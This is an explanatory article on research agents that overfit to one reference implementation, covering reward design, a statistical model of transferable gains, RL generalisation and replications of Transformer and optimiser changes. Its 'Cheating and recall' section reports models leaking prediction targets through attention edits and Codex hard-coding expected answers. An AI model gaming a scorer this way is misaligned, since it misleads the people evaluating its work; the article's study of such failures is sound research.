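# Overfitting research agents to a single reference implementation

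## How research agents are rewarded for improving a given implementation

A research agent is a language model with tools that proposes changes to a machine-learning system, writes the code for them and runs experiments to see whether they help. Developers train and test these agents by giving them a working program, often a short script that trains a small language model, and rewarding changes that improve its score. The reference implementation is the program whose score the agent has to beat, and it is usually also the code the agent starts from. A machine-learning model overfits when it learns features of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. Similarly, an agent rewarded for improving a single script might get better at improving that script without getting better at research in general.

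Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small version of this arrangement. The agent may edit only one file, which contains a language model, its training loop and its optimiser (the rule that uses the model's errors to adjust its learned weights). After each edit, the model trains for five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the edit if the resulting model predicts unseen text better than before, and otherwise discards it. The agent can run about a hundred experiments in a night.

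### One episode

*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) defines a task as a written description of the problem, a dataset, starting code, and an evaluation procedure that turns any submission into one number. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the starting code to the reward. The agent has a limited number of rounds. In each round it sees the files and outputs so far, reasons in text, and then opens or edits a file, runs a command, or submits. It may submit more than once, and its best submission counts.

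*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter episode with a single idea. One of its two environments is a script based on nanoGPT, a compact public program that trains a 124-million-parameter copy of the language model GPT-2 on web text. The agent reads the script and describes an improvement in plain English. A language model then writes ten versions of the code change in parallel. If a version can't be applied to the script, the model gets the error log and up to two chances to repair that version. The first version that can be applied becomes the patch. The patched script trains for 25 minutes on eight GPUs, and frozen code then measures the validation loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on. The reward is one divided by that loss, and a run that crashes earns 0.

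This reward gives an agent more than 25 times as much for producing code that runs at all as for going from a harmless edit to the best one anybody found. The unmodified script reaches a loss of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307, while the best patch in the study reached 3.141, for a reward of 0.318.

### From a score to a reward

Many designs state the result relative to the reference implementation instead. The plain form is a difference:

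*reward = score of the patched code − score of the reference implementation*

with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. In the other environment that Si and colleagues built, the agent improves a program that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. The reference implementation reaches 48.0% accuracy and the best patch 69.4%, so the plain reward would be 21.4 percentage points. On the nanoGPT script, the best patch cut the time needed to reach a set loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, for a plain reward of 16.2 minutes. Points and minutes do not average, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants to train or test on several tasks at once.

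RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering environments from METR (an organisation that measures what AI agents can do), uses a scaled score:

*scaled reward = (score of the patched code − score of the starting code) ÷ (score of the reference solution − score of the starting code)*

The starting code scores 0, and the reference solution, a known good answer to the task, scores 1. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) score 26 engineering tasks this way and liken their formula to RE-Bench's.

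Si and colleagues' figures provide an example, with the best human results as the reference solutions. For mathematics, the best human result is 68.8%, from a student on a Stanford course that set the same problem, so the scaled reward is (69.4 − 48.0) ÷ (68.8 − 48.0), or 1.03. For nanoGPT, the best human result is 2.1 minutes, from a public speed competition, so the scaled reward is (19.7 − 35.9) ÷ (2.1 − 35.9), or 0.48. The same formula works when lower scores are better because the minus signs cancel. The agent did slightly better than the best human on mathematics and got about halfway from the starting time to the best human time on nanoGPT. The raw improvements of 21.4 points and 16.2 minutes don't show this.

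An agent's score depends heavily on what a value of 1 represents. In OWE-Bench it is sometimes an exact answer, sometimes an engineering estimate of what is physically attainable, and sometimes a margin beyond the best known result. Cole and colleagues also cap scores at 1. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten research repositories and sets the theoretical optimum at 1 and the repository's own algorithm at 0.1. On this scale, the mathematics patch that just scored 1.03 would get 0.47, because a score of 1 requires 100% accuracy rather than matching a good student's work.

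Designers also have to decide how to score failures. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) scores the percentage improvement over a published baseline and gives 0 to anything below it, so a slightly worse model and a ruined one score the same. Chi and colleagues object to win-or-lose rewards because they don't help a learning agent distinguish among its many failures. In their tests, 124 of 290 attempts performed worse than the repository's original algorithm. The one direct comparison supports their objection. In *ML-Agent* (2025), replacing a scaled difference with a win-or-lose reward led to noticeably worse performance. Rescaling by itself seems to matter less. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) used the grader's raw score as the reward and found no significant difference after rescaling it to between 0 and 1. The comparison point can also change during training,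 as in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025), where the reward for each new solution is its margin over the previous one.

For any given task, though, all of these formulas use the agent's score from a single codebase. A scaled reward of 0.48 may combine gains that would recur in other implementations of the same problem with gains specific to that codebase, and the reward alone is not enough to separate them.

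### Why designers fix one implementation

The most obvious reason to reward agents on a single implementation is that adding another takes more compute and expert time. To train an agent on the nanoGPT script, Si and colleagues ran 128 ideas at a time on eight GPUs each, so each training step took 1,024 GPUs. Testing each idea in a second codebase would roughly double the compute. Human baselines also take a lot of work. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 experts made 71 attempts on RE-Bench's environments, with eight hours for each attempt. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that they were instructed to get the best score they could. That is 568 hours of expert work for seven environments, and a new environment would need its own expert attempts.

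A fixed implementation also makes results comparable. Chi and colleagues run the repository's original algorithm and the agent's version on the same hardware, with the same time budget and evaluator. The two runs differ only in source code, so if the agent's version performs better, the agent's change is the cause. Karpathy fixes training time at five minutes for a similar reason, so that runs remain comparable whether the agent has changed the model's size or its whole architecture. He acknowledges that the loop finds the best model for one's own machine in that time, and that people with other machines cannot compare their results with it.

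Once the code, data and metric are fixed, a program can score a change by running it. Cole and colleagues refuse to use a language model as a judge at all, because such judges can favour their own outputs, miss errors in code and be fooled by text planted in the submission. There is no comparable automatic check for whether a change is a good idea in general, short of trying it in many places.

### Search and reinforcement learning

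A reward can drive two quite different processes, and Si and colleagues ran both in the same environments.

Evolutionary search generates many candidates, keeps the good ones and builds on them. On the nanoGPT script, the model proposed 80 ideas in each round and the system ran them all. In the second round, half of the requests showed the model ideas that had beaten the baseline and asked for variants combining their strengths, and the other half asked for new ideas. The share of variants grew as the search went on. The search selects patches without changing the model's weights, so the next search starts with the same model. Karpathy's keep-or-discard loop is about the simplest search of this kind.

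Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. The model produces a large group of ideas in response to one prompt, the system runs them, and an update makes the ideas with above-average rewards more likely in future and the others less likely. Because each reward is compared with the group's average, subtracting the same reference score from every reward doesn't change this kind of update. Si and colleagues used a single prompt for each environment, containing that environment's code, so everything the model learned in a training run came from one codebase. The model keeps the altered weights when it is used on other tasks.

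Training can also change a model's weights through imitation instead of rewards. Cai and colleagues filter recorded runs of GPT-5 by score, then train smaller, weaker models to imitate the runs that remain. An agent trained this way can also pick up habits that suit only the code in the recordings.

### Overfitted patches and overfitted agents

Suppose a training script sets the learning rate, the step size of the weight updates, too low. An agent doubles it and the loss falls. The improvement is real and reproducible in that script. But in a second script for the same problem that already has a good learning rate, doubling it has no effect or makes the result worse. The agent's change is an overfitted patch, which means it raises the score on one codebase but not on other implementations of the same problem.

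Si and colleagues report a result that may be a real case of this overfitting. In the mathematics environment, one model's search produced a bare form of reinforcement learning, without two of the usual corrections, that outperformed the standard algorithm "in this particular experiment setup". The result may be a sound discovery or a quirk of the setup. They did not test whether any of their ideas carry over to larger scales or other datasets, which they list as the study's first limitation.

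Suppose we train an agent by reinforcement learning on a script whose learning rate is too low. Doubling the rate earns a reward every time, so training makes the agent more likely to propose it. When the agent is then given an image classifier with a sensible learning rate, it proposes doubling that rate too, and does no better than it did before training. The agent has overfitted, because training improved its results on the codebase it trained on but not on unseen code or problems.

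An agent can write overfitted patches without being overfitted itself, and the reverse is also possible. An agent might learn to measure how each new script responds to different learning rates and then pick the best one. Each patch would be useless in the next script, but the skill would carry over. Or an agent might train on a script that lacks warm-up (starting with small steps and gradually enlarging them) and learn only to add it. That patch could help in many codebases, but the agent could do little for a script that already had warm-up. Search alone can produce many overfitted patches, but it cannot overfit the agent because it doesn't change the agent's weights.

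To test a patch for overfitting, one makes the same change in another implementation and measures again. To test an agent, one compares the model's results on unseen code before and after training. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) considers a related problem, that an agent may improve by exploiting patterns peculiar to one benchmark. It tested for this by freezing the improved code and running it on two other benchmarks, where it still beat the original. This is evidence that the improved code works on new tasks, but it doesn't show how the same change would perform in different code.

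### Cheating and recall

Overfitting is easy to confuse with cheating the scorer, which raises the score without improving even the reference implementation. Early in their work, Si and colleagues several times saw models change the attention mechanism (the part of a language model that draws on earlier text) so that it leaked the words to be predicted. They then froze the evaluation settings and made the model predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time in the final test. These defences do not stop overfitted patches, which stay within the rules and do improve the reference implementation.

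The evidence on memorised answers is less clear-cut. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to write a program that finds which verses of the Quran occur in a speech transcript. In the first study, the agents could see the expected answers. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded between 19 and 41 specific verse numbers in each of three runs, and its average error score was about ten times lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Code, which hard-coded none. In the second study, the researchers added a held-out test set, told the agents about it and stopped showing expected answers in failure reports. Neither agent memorised answers this time, and on the held-out data Codex's general method did somewhat better than Claude Code's at finding and splitting verses (an error of 0.085 against 0.121). Because the researchers changed several things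 at once, the change in behaviour cannot be attributed to the held-out data alone.

Held-out data exposes memorised answers, but it is much less effective at detecting an overfitted patch. The doubled learning rate from the earlier example would also lower the loss on fresh text run through the same script, so detecting it requires testing on held-out code.

Whether an agent recalled a patch from its training data is weak evidence about where the patch works. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) contains 19 tasks built from the public competition to train nanoGPT faster. Each task starts from one record-holding script, and the score is the share of the next record's speed-up that the agent recovers, which is equivalent to the scaled reward. The next record is already public, so a model may have read it during training. A recalled patch can still be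 a general improvement. The optimiser Muon, for example, came out of this competition and later proved useful in training much larger models. An agent that reproduces Muon from memory has a patch that transfers, but its success is poor evidence that it could find the next such improvement. The tested models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled to match the records even with detailed hints, so access to a published answer was evidently not enough for them. Models trained since then have had more opportunity to read the records.

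## Why one implementation cannot separate general from specific gains

Suppose a patch lowers a training script's loss by 0.05. All of that might be general gain, which would recur in other implementations. Or the general gain might be only 0.01, with the other 0.04 arising because the patch suits this particular script. The patch might even do harm in most codebases (−0.02) but suit this one well enough to make up for it (0.07). The measured improvement is 0.05 in all three cases.

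### Splitting a patch's gain

A simple statistical model gives an idea of how much of a winning patch's gain to expect in other codebases. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it treats the gain on codebase *c* as a sum:

*gain on codebase c = g + h_c*

Here g is a patch's general gain, which is the same in every codebase, and h_c is its gain specific to codebase c. In the model, g and h_c are independent and normally distributed with mean zero across all the patches an agent might propose. So the average patch changes nothing, and a patch's general gain doesn't help predict its codebase-specific gain.

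The agent tries N patches, tests each on the same K codebases and keeps the one with the highest average gain. Averaging leaves g unchanged, but the specific gains partly cancel out, and their variance (the square of the standard deviation) falls from var(h) to var(h)/K. With normal distributions, the best estimate of g is the measured average multiplied by g's share of the total variance. The expected share of the winner's measured gain that transfers to a new codebase is therefore

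*share = var(g) ÷ (var(g) + var(h)/K)*

If general gains have a standard deviation of 1 and specific gains have a standard deviation of 2, their variances are 1 and 4. With one codebase, the general share of the measured gain is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging over four codebases cuts the specific variance to 1, so the share rises to 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5. With 16 codebases it is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The share doesn't depend on the number of patches. A longer search on one codebase finds patches with larger general gains, but four fifths of the measured gain is still specific to that codebase.

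For K = 1, this is the formula that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives for optimising a score that equals the true objective plus independent noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Its example is drafting basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

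Anyone who knew both variances could correct for this by multiplying the measured gain by 0.2. But a search on one codebase shows only their total. A total of 5 could be 1 for general gains and 4 for specific ones, or the reverse, so the share that transfers could be 0.2 or 0.8. Testing more patches on the same codebase makes the estimate of the total more precise but doesn't split it. A second codebase makes the split possible because the general gain, g, is the only part that the two measurements have in common. If a researcher tests the same random batch of patches in both codebases, the correlation between the two sets of gains estimates the share that transfers.

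Even a perfect correction wouldn't help the agent choose a better patch, because it multiplies every gain by the same number, which doesn't change how the patches rank.

### How many codebases a fixed budget should cover

Testing on more codebases leaves fewer patches to choose from. With about 100 runs, an agent can test 100 patches on one codebase, 25 on four, or 6 on 16. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.97 for the best of 25 and 1.27 for the best of 6. Multiplying each figure by the standard deviation of the average gain gives the winner's expected measured gain. Multiplying that by the share of variance that comes from general gains gives the part expected to transfer.

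| Codebases (K) | Patches (N) | Measured gain of the winner | Share that transfers | Transferred gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.61 | 0.2 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.78 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 6 | 1.42 | 0.8 | 1.13 |

Searching on four codebases gives 24% more transferred gain than searching on one, and five would do about as well. A search on one codebase would need over 600 runs to match that. The one-codebase search would still look better on scores alone, because its measured gain is twice as large. With 16 codebases the measurement is much more reliable, but the best of six patches usually isn't very good.

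This advantage depends on specific gains being large. If their standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 2, one codebase would be the best choice, with a transferred gain of 2.24 against 2.12 for two codebases. One and two codebases break even at a standard deviation of about 0.8, so deciding whether to add a second requires measuring how much specific gains vary.

Plant breeders face the same trade-off, where varieties correspond to patches and test locations to codebases. *Statistics and data science unlock the predictive power of quantitative genetics* explains that progress in breeders' standard equation depends on the intensity and accuracy of selection, as well as on genetic variance and the length of a breeding cycle. *Optimizing multi-environment trials in the Southern US Rice belt* estimates that testing at fewer locations would save one programme $48,750, enough to try 650 new varieties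 at a single location. But *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* reports that classic studies of how to use a fixed number of plots favoured as many locations as possible, with one plot at each.

The second finding has a direct counterpart in code. Two runs of the same patch in the same script can differ because of random initialisation, so researchers often repeat runs and average the results. Repeating runs in the same script does not reduce h_c. Running the patch once in each of four codebases averages out the random variation as well as four runs in one codebase would, and it also reduces the specific gain. However, somebody has to rewrite the patch for each codebase.

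### Where the model could go wrong

The zero mean is probably too generous, since many of the finished attempts in Chi and colleagues' tests did worse than the original algorithm. If the average patch has a general gain of −1, the estimate moves towards −1 instead of 0. A patch that gains 3 on one codebase has an expected general gain of −1 + 0.2 × (3 + 1), or −0.2. It clearly improves the reference implementation but would probably make others slightly worse.

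The codebases may also resemble one another. Two scripts derived from nanoGPT have much of their code in common, so a patch that works because of a quirk in one will often work in the other. If specific gains have a correlation of 0.5 across the test codebases, then testing on 16 of them gives a share of 0.32 for an unrelated codebase, instead of 0.8. Adding more codebases with the same correlation cannot raise the share above one third.

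Normal distributions also make very large gains extremely rare, and the effect of selection depends heavily on that assumption. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), Goodhart's law is weak when the error in a measure is normal. When the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated, so that selecting harder does damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that selection remains useful as long as the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that extreme values are more common in the goal. Among research patches, either general gains (the goal) or specific gains (the error) could have the heavier tail. An occasional invention like Muon gives general gains a heavy tail, but a serious bug in the reference implementation does the same for specific gains, since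 fixing it brings a huge improvement that doesn't transfer to codebases without the bug.

In the normal model, a higher measured gain always means a higher expected general gain. But in the reward-model experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the true score did not keep rising with the measured one, so at least one real optimisation process has done worse than the model predicts.

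### Agents that need not read the code

For agents, the problem starts with a fixed prompt, which Si and colleagues used throughout their training runs. In the earlier example of a script whose learning rate is too low, two policies (rules for choosing what to do) would lead the agent to double the rate. One reads the script and diagnoses the problem, while the other proposes doubling the rate whatever the script contains. Both earn full reward, so training on this script alone gives no reason to favour the first. The second may even do slightly better, because diagnosis takes time and sometimes goes wrong.

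Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for games with a fixed set of training levels. A policy that relies only on the general rules of the game can score lower on those levels than one that recognises each level and replays the best moves for it. They compare the policy that recognises levels to a speed-runner, a player who memorises a level to finish it as fast as possible.

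Their experiment used CoinRun, a platform game with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. An agent trained on 500 levels averaged 9.74 on those levels and 7.47 on new ones. An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels averaged 9.14 in training and 9.05 on new levels. The second agent had the lower training score, so a developer who chose by training score would have picked the one that generalised worse.

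*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to show how this happens even when the agent has all the information it needs. A robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. Training favours the map because the robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the map, and peeking would have been safer. For a research agent, peeking corresponds to running a few small experiments on an unfamiliar script before editing it.

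Ghosh and colleagues also found that when they trained a standard algorithm on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

An environment can make investigation necessary. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid game in which four buttons move the agent in four directions, and it reshuffles the buttons for every new environment. An agent could memorise buttons that never changed, but here it has to work them out in each environment and carry notes from one task to the next. Training raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate from about 18% to 45% on tasks it attempted from scratch, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth task in an environment.

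### The gap between training and test tasks

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe this situation as a contextual Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a collection of tasks in which a context, such as a random seed or a list of settings, determines which task the agent gets. The context stays the same throughout an episode. For a research agent, it would be the codebase together with its data and metric. The agent trains on one set of contexts and takes its test on another, and the generalisation gap is

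*gap = average reward on the training tasks − average reward on the test tasks*

Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on the gap alone, since a random policy has a gap of about zero. They recommend looking first at performance on the test tasks. Suppose an agent scores 0.3 on both its training codebase and unseen ones, and after training it scores 0.8 on the training codebase and 0.5 on the unseen ones. Its gap has grown from 0 to 0.3, but it has also become much better on unseen code, so it isn't overfitted. The size of the gap also means little when the tasks' rewards aren't comparable, such as percentage points on one task and minutes on another.

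Some theory limits how large the gap can be. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove a limit for language models trained on automatically checkable tasks. For rewards between 0 and 1 and many sampled answers per task, it comes to

*gap ≤ √[(0.69 C + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2m]*

where m is the number of training tasks, C is the size in bits of the compressed change to the model's weights, and δ is the accepted risk that the limit fails. More tasks lower the limit, and a larger change to the weights raises it. With one training task and a 5% risk, even a one-bit change gives a limit of 1.48, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1. Sampling more attempts at the same task doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how well the agent does on that task. Si and colleagues' 128 ideas per training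 step all answered one prompt, so m stayed at 1.

The theorem also assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution. A designer who picks one well-known script by hand hasn't drawn it at random from all the code an agent might work on.

An agent may still succeed without a guarantee. Kirk and colleagues point out that generalisation always needs some assumption about what the tasks have in common. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies training on a single context and assumes that the environment's behaviour and rewards change in a regular way with the context. That assumption is reasonable for something like the weight of a robot's arm, but harder to defend for code, where a script either has warm-up or doesn't, and where one changed line can reverse the effect of a patch. Still, in a pole-balancing task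 in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024), performance got worse as the new task moved further from the training task. An agent trained on nanoGPT would presumably do better on a closely related implementation than on an image classifier.

*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training in few environments usually produces an overfitted policy. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), game-playing agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on unseen ones. However, those agents, unlike a language model, learned to play almost from scratch.

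### Code to edit, test bed and number to beat

A reference implementation is usually the code the agent edits, the test bed that produces the score, and the source of the number to beat. Designers can change each of these separately. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscoGen, a program that generates research tasks and has separate settings for all three. One setting determines whether the agent starts from working baseline code or from empty functions. Another chooses the hidden datasets for the final test, and a third can change the goal to reducing the time or energy needed to reach a given proportion of the baseline's score.

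Giving an agent baseline code makes a task easier but also narrows the range of patches the agent is likely to try. In Goldie and colleagues' comparison, one model produced valid solutions in 92.4% of attempts when it started from baseline code and in 75.4% when it started from empty functions. But the algorithms it built from baseline code often stayed close to the original.

The number to beat matters much less. GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models, gives each attempt in a group an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces that attempt:

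*advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards*

In any update that compares rewards with the group's average, subtracting the same reference score from every reward leaves the differences from that average unchanged. The standard deviation that those differences are divided by doesn't change either. Suppose four patches reach accuracies of 46%, 50%, 54% and 58%. Their average is 52%, so the differences are −6, −2, 2 and 6 points. Subtracting a reference score of 48% gives rewards of −2, 2, 6 and 10 points, which average 4 and have the same differences from their average. Dividing every reward by a constant, as the scaled reward does, has no effect on the result of that division, because the differences and the standard deviation change in the same proportion.

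A threshold is different because the reward doesn't depend on how far a score is above or below it. If a patch earns 1 for beating 48% and 0 otherwise, the four patches earn 0, 1, 1 and 1, and training reinforces the patch at 50% as much as the one at 58%. With a threshold of 60%, all four earn 0 and the agent learns nothing from them. Giving 0 to everything below the baseline, or capping scores at 1, has a similar effect on part of the range. If the reference score is weak, an agent trained with such rewards can learn to stop at small, safe improvements.

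Adding more scores to beat would therefore do little to reduce overfitting. Patches overfit to the test bed because h_c becomes part of the score when the patched code runs. Agents overfit to the test bed and also to the code they edit, since a policy does not need to read code that never changes.

### Whether training only brings out existing skill

The main reason to doubt all this is that a pretrained language model may already be able to diagnose a training script, because its pretraining data includes a great deal of code and many research papers. Training on one codebase might then simply make the model use that skill more often, and the skill would work on other codebases too.

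Some results in mathematics support this view. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in an eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5. The model then solved 91% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Twenty-six bytes is too little to hold the mathematics needed, so the model presumably had most of the skill already. Training by imitation needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, heavily compressed updates kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary ones. Reinforcement learning on a single mathematics problem has even improved models' results on other problems.

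A small update can store few memorised answers, but the agent can still be overfitted. Twenty-six bytes is 208 bits, and a general preference for doubling the learning rate would take far fewer. Under Zhu and colleagues' formula, even an update this small needs 80 training tasks to bring the limit below 1, and about 8,000 to bring it down to 0.1. Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case, since rules of algebra apply to every problem, while a good learning rate for one script may be wrong for another.

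An agent could make both general and specific gains in the same training run. On Si and colleagues' nanoGPT script, a crash lowers an agent's reward far more than the best patch raises it. While some patches in a group still crash, almost all the variation in reward comes from whether the code runs, and the skill of writing code that runs should carry over to other codebases. Once every patch runs, GRPO divides by a very small standard deviation, so tiny differences in loss produce advantages as large as crashes did before. From then on, training rewards whatever suits the script. If this account is right, the agent's results on unseen code should rise early in training and then level off or fall, so a single test at the end could miss both the improvement and the later overfitting.

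## Published improvements re-tested in a different codebase

Human researchers also tend to develop an improvement in one codebase, and others have re-implemented many of these improvements elsewhere. Two studies re-tested dozens of changes to the Transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models. Their results give a rough idea of how often a gain in one implementation appears in another.

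### More than 40 modifications in one codebase

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, re-implemented more than 40 published modifications in Mesh TensorFlow, a library for training large models. Their baseline was a 223-million-parameter version of the original Transformer with two small updates. They trained each variant on web text, then trained it further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They also trained each variant from scratch to translate English into German. Wherever they could, they kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation close to the baseline's. They ran the first eighth of the web-text training five times to measure random variation.

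They used the same hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) for nearly every variant, arguing that a truly useful modification should work without special settings.

Only 15 of the 51 variants finished with a lower loss than the baseline's 1.838. Five of those 15 use gated activation functions, which let each layer scale its own signals up or down. The best of the five, SwiGLU, reached 1.789 with no more parameters or computation than the baseline. Narang and colleagues sort the modifications that helped into minor changes like SwiGLU, changes that add parameters or slow the model down, and changes that researchers invented in Mesh TensorFlow.

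The Synthesizer, mixture of experts and the Switch Transformer were invented in Mesh TensorFlow, the codebase used for the re-test. Their success there is thin evidence that methods work better in the codebase where they were invented, though Narang and colleagues conjecture that gains may depend strongly on implementation details. Every variant of these methods that lowered the final loss also had more parameters than the baseline, from 243 million for one Synthesizer to 1.1 billion for the Switch Transformer. The three types of Synthesizer that replaced the usual attention mechanism, instead of adding to it, did much worse than the baseline. Some of the inventors also worked on the replication, including William Fedus, a co-inventor of the Switch Transformer, so the methods may have succeeded because their inventors knew how to make them work.

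A second set of runs gives more direct evidence that a gain can depend on the surrounding code. Narang and colleagues repeated the comparison after changing how the baseline represents word order, from the distance between words to a learned marker for each position in the text. The table shows how much some of the modifications reduced the final loss with each baseline.

| Modification | Reduction with relative distances | Reduction with learned positions |
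|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.053 | 0.019 |
| SwiGLU | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| RMS normalisation | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| Shared decoder embeddings | 0.011 | −0.006 |
| 18 thinner layers instead of 12 | 0.007 | −0.013 |

Of the 15 variants that beat the first baseline, 12 also beat the second. The other three had improved on the first by 0.011 or less, and each final loss comes from a single run, so random variation could explain those reversals. It is less likely to explain the result for mixture of experts, which lost almost two thirds of its gain. Swapping one component is a much milder test than moving to a different codebase, which would probably eliminate more of the gains.

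### Newer modifications in larger models

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They tested 19 modifications (their count of 20 methods includes the baseline). They put each one into the same 1.2-billion-parameter model and trained it on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. Their main measure was average accuracy on 12 language tasks.

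To measure how much accuracy varies by chance, they trained the baseline three times with different random seeds, which change the model's starting weights. The standard deviation was 0.21 percentage points. They treated a modification as provisionally better or worse if it differed from the baseline by more than two standard deviations. Six modifications were better, six were worse and seven were within two standard deviations of the baseline.

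Some of the six improvements could still be false positives. If each of 19 useless modifications has a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each modification has to meet a threshold of about 0.26%. Only two of the improvements met it. Softpick, which makes the model ignore words that would otherwise get little attention, raised accuracy by 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which changes where each layer rescales its signals, raised it by 0.7 points. Five of the harmful modifications also met the threshold.

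Even Softpick's result is less secure than it looks, because the correction treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as if it were exact. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two sets of runs with a test designed for small samples. The test gave a 0.53% probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference, which is above the 0.26% threshold, so Softpick would have failed the correction on this test. They also write in the main text that each seed changes the order of the training data, but in an appendix that the order stays fixed. If it did stay fixed, the real variation between runs is probably larger than they measured.

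Zhao and colleagues then tried 13 configurations at 3 billion parameters, including the baseline, and ten trained to completion. HybridNorm broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. They attribute this to a known weakness of its design, in which signals become more variable as layers are added, and the larger model has 28 layers instead of 24. Of the 19 modifications, only Softpick both passed the correction at the smaller size and trained to completion at the larger one.

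But counting only Softpick probably makes transfer look rarer than it is. Seven promising modifications completed training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Six of them had failed the correction at 1.2 billion. The seven comparisons share a single baseline run, so if that run scored low by chance, all seven gains would look larger than they are. Still, the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation measured in the smaller model. Failing the correction means the evidence for a gain was weak, and with one run per modification, a modest general gain could easily fail it.

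### Why a gain might not reappear

A published modification can fail to replicate because the code is different, but replications usually change other things too, such as the model size, data and settings. Other studies help separate these causes.

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five implementations of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on 56 video games. Three implementations outperformed humans in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. The main cause was small differences in the code. In a pilot study of another algorithm, for example, one library began to reduce the agent's random exploration immediately and another waited until much later. When Hundal and colleagues repeated a published experiment with a different implementation of one algorithm,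 two of the three outcomes they tested reversed, which is good evidence that code alone can reverse a finding. But training a game-playing agent involves many more implementation choices like this than training a language model on text, so reversals may be less common with language models.

Weak baselines explain many of the gains that disappear when researchers re-test optimisers. Researchers often claim that a new optimiser trains 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately, and found that none of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast. Several earlier papers had compared their optimisers with AdamW in a standard recipe whose learning rate was too low, and correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Soap, one of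 the few optimisers whose inventors had tuned the baseline separately, came closest to its published speed-up.

The optimiser Sophia shows how a gain can depend on a specific piece of code even when researchers tune the baseline properly. Its inventors claimed that it was twice as fast as AdamW, and they had found the best learning rate for AdamW in their codebase. However, their data loader did not fully shuffle the training data, which made that learning rate much lower than it would be with full shuffling. More tuning in the same codebase would not have revealed the problem. In Wen and colleagues' code, which shuffles properly, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW in models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

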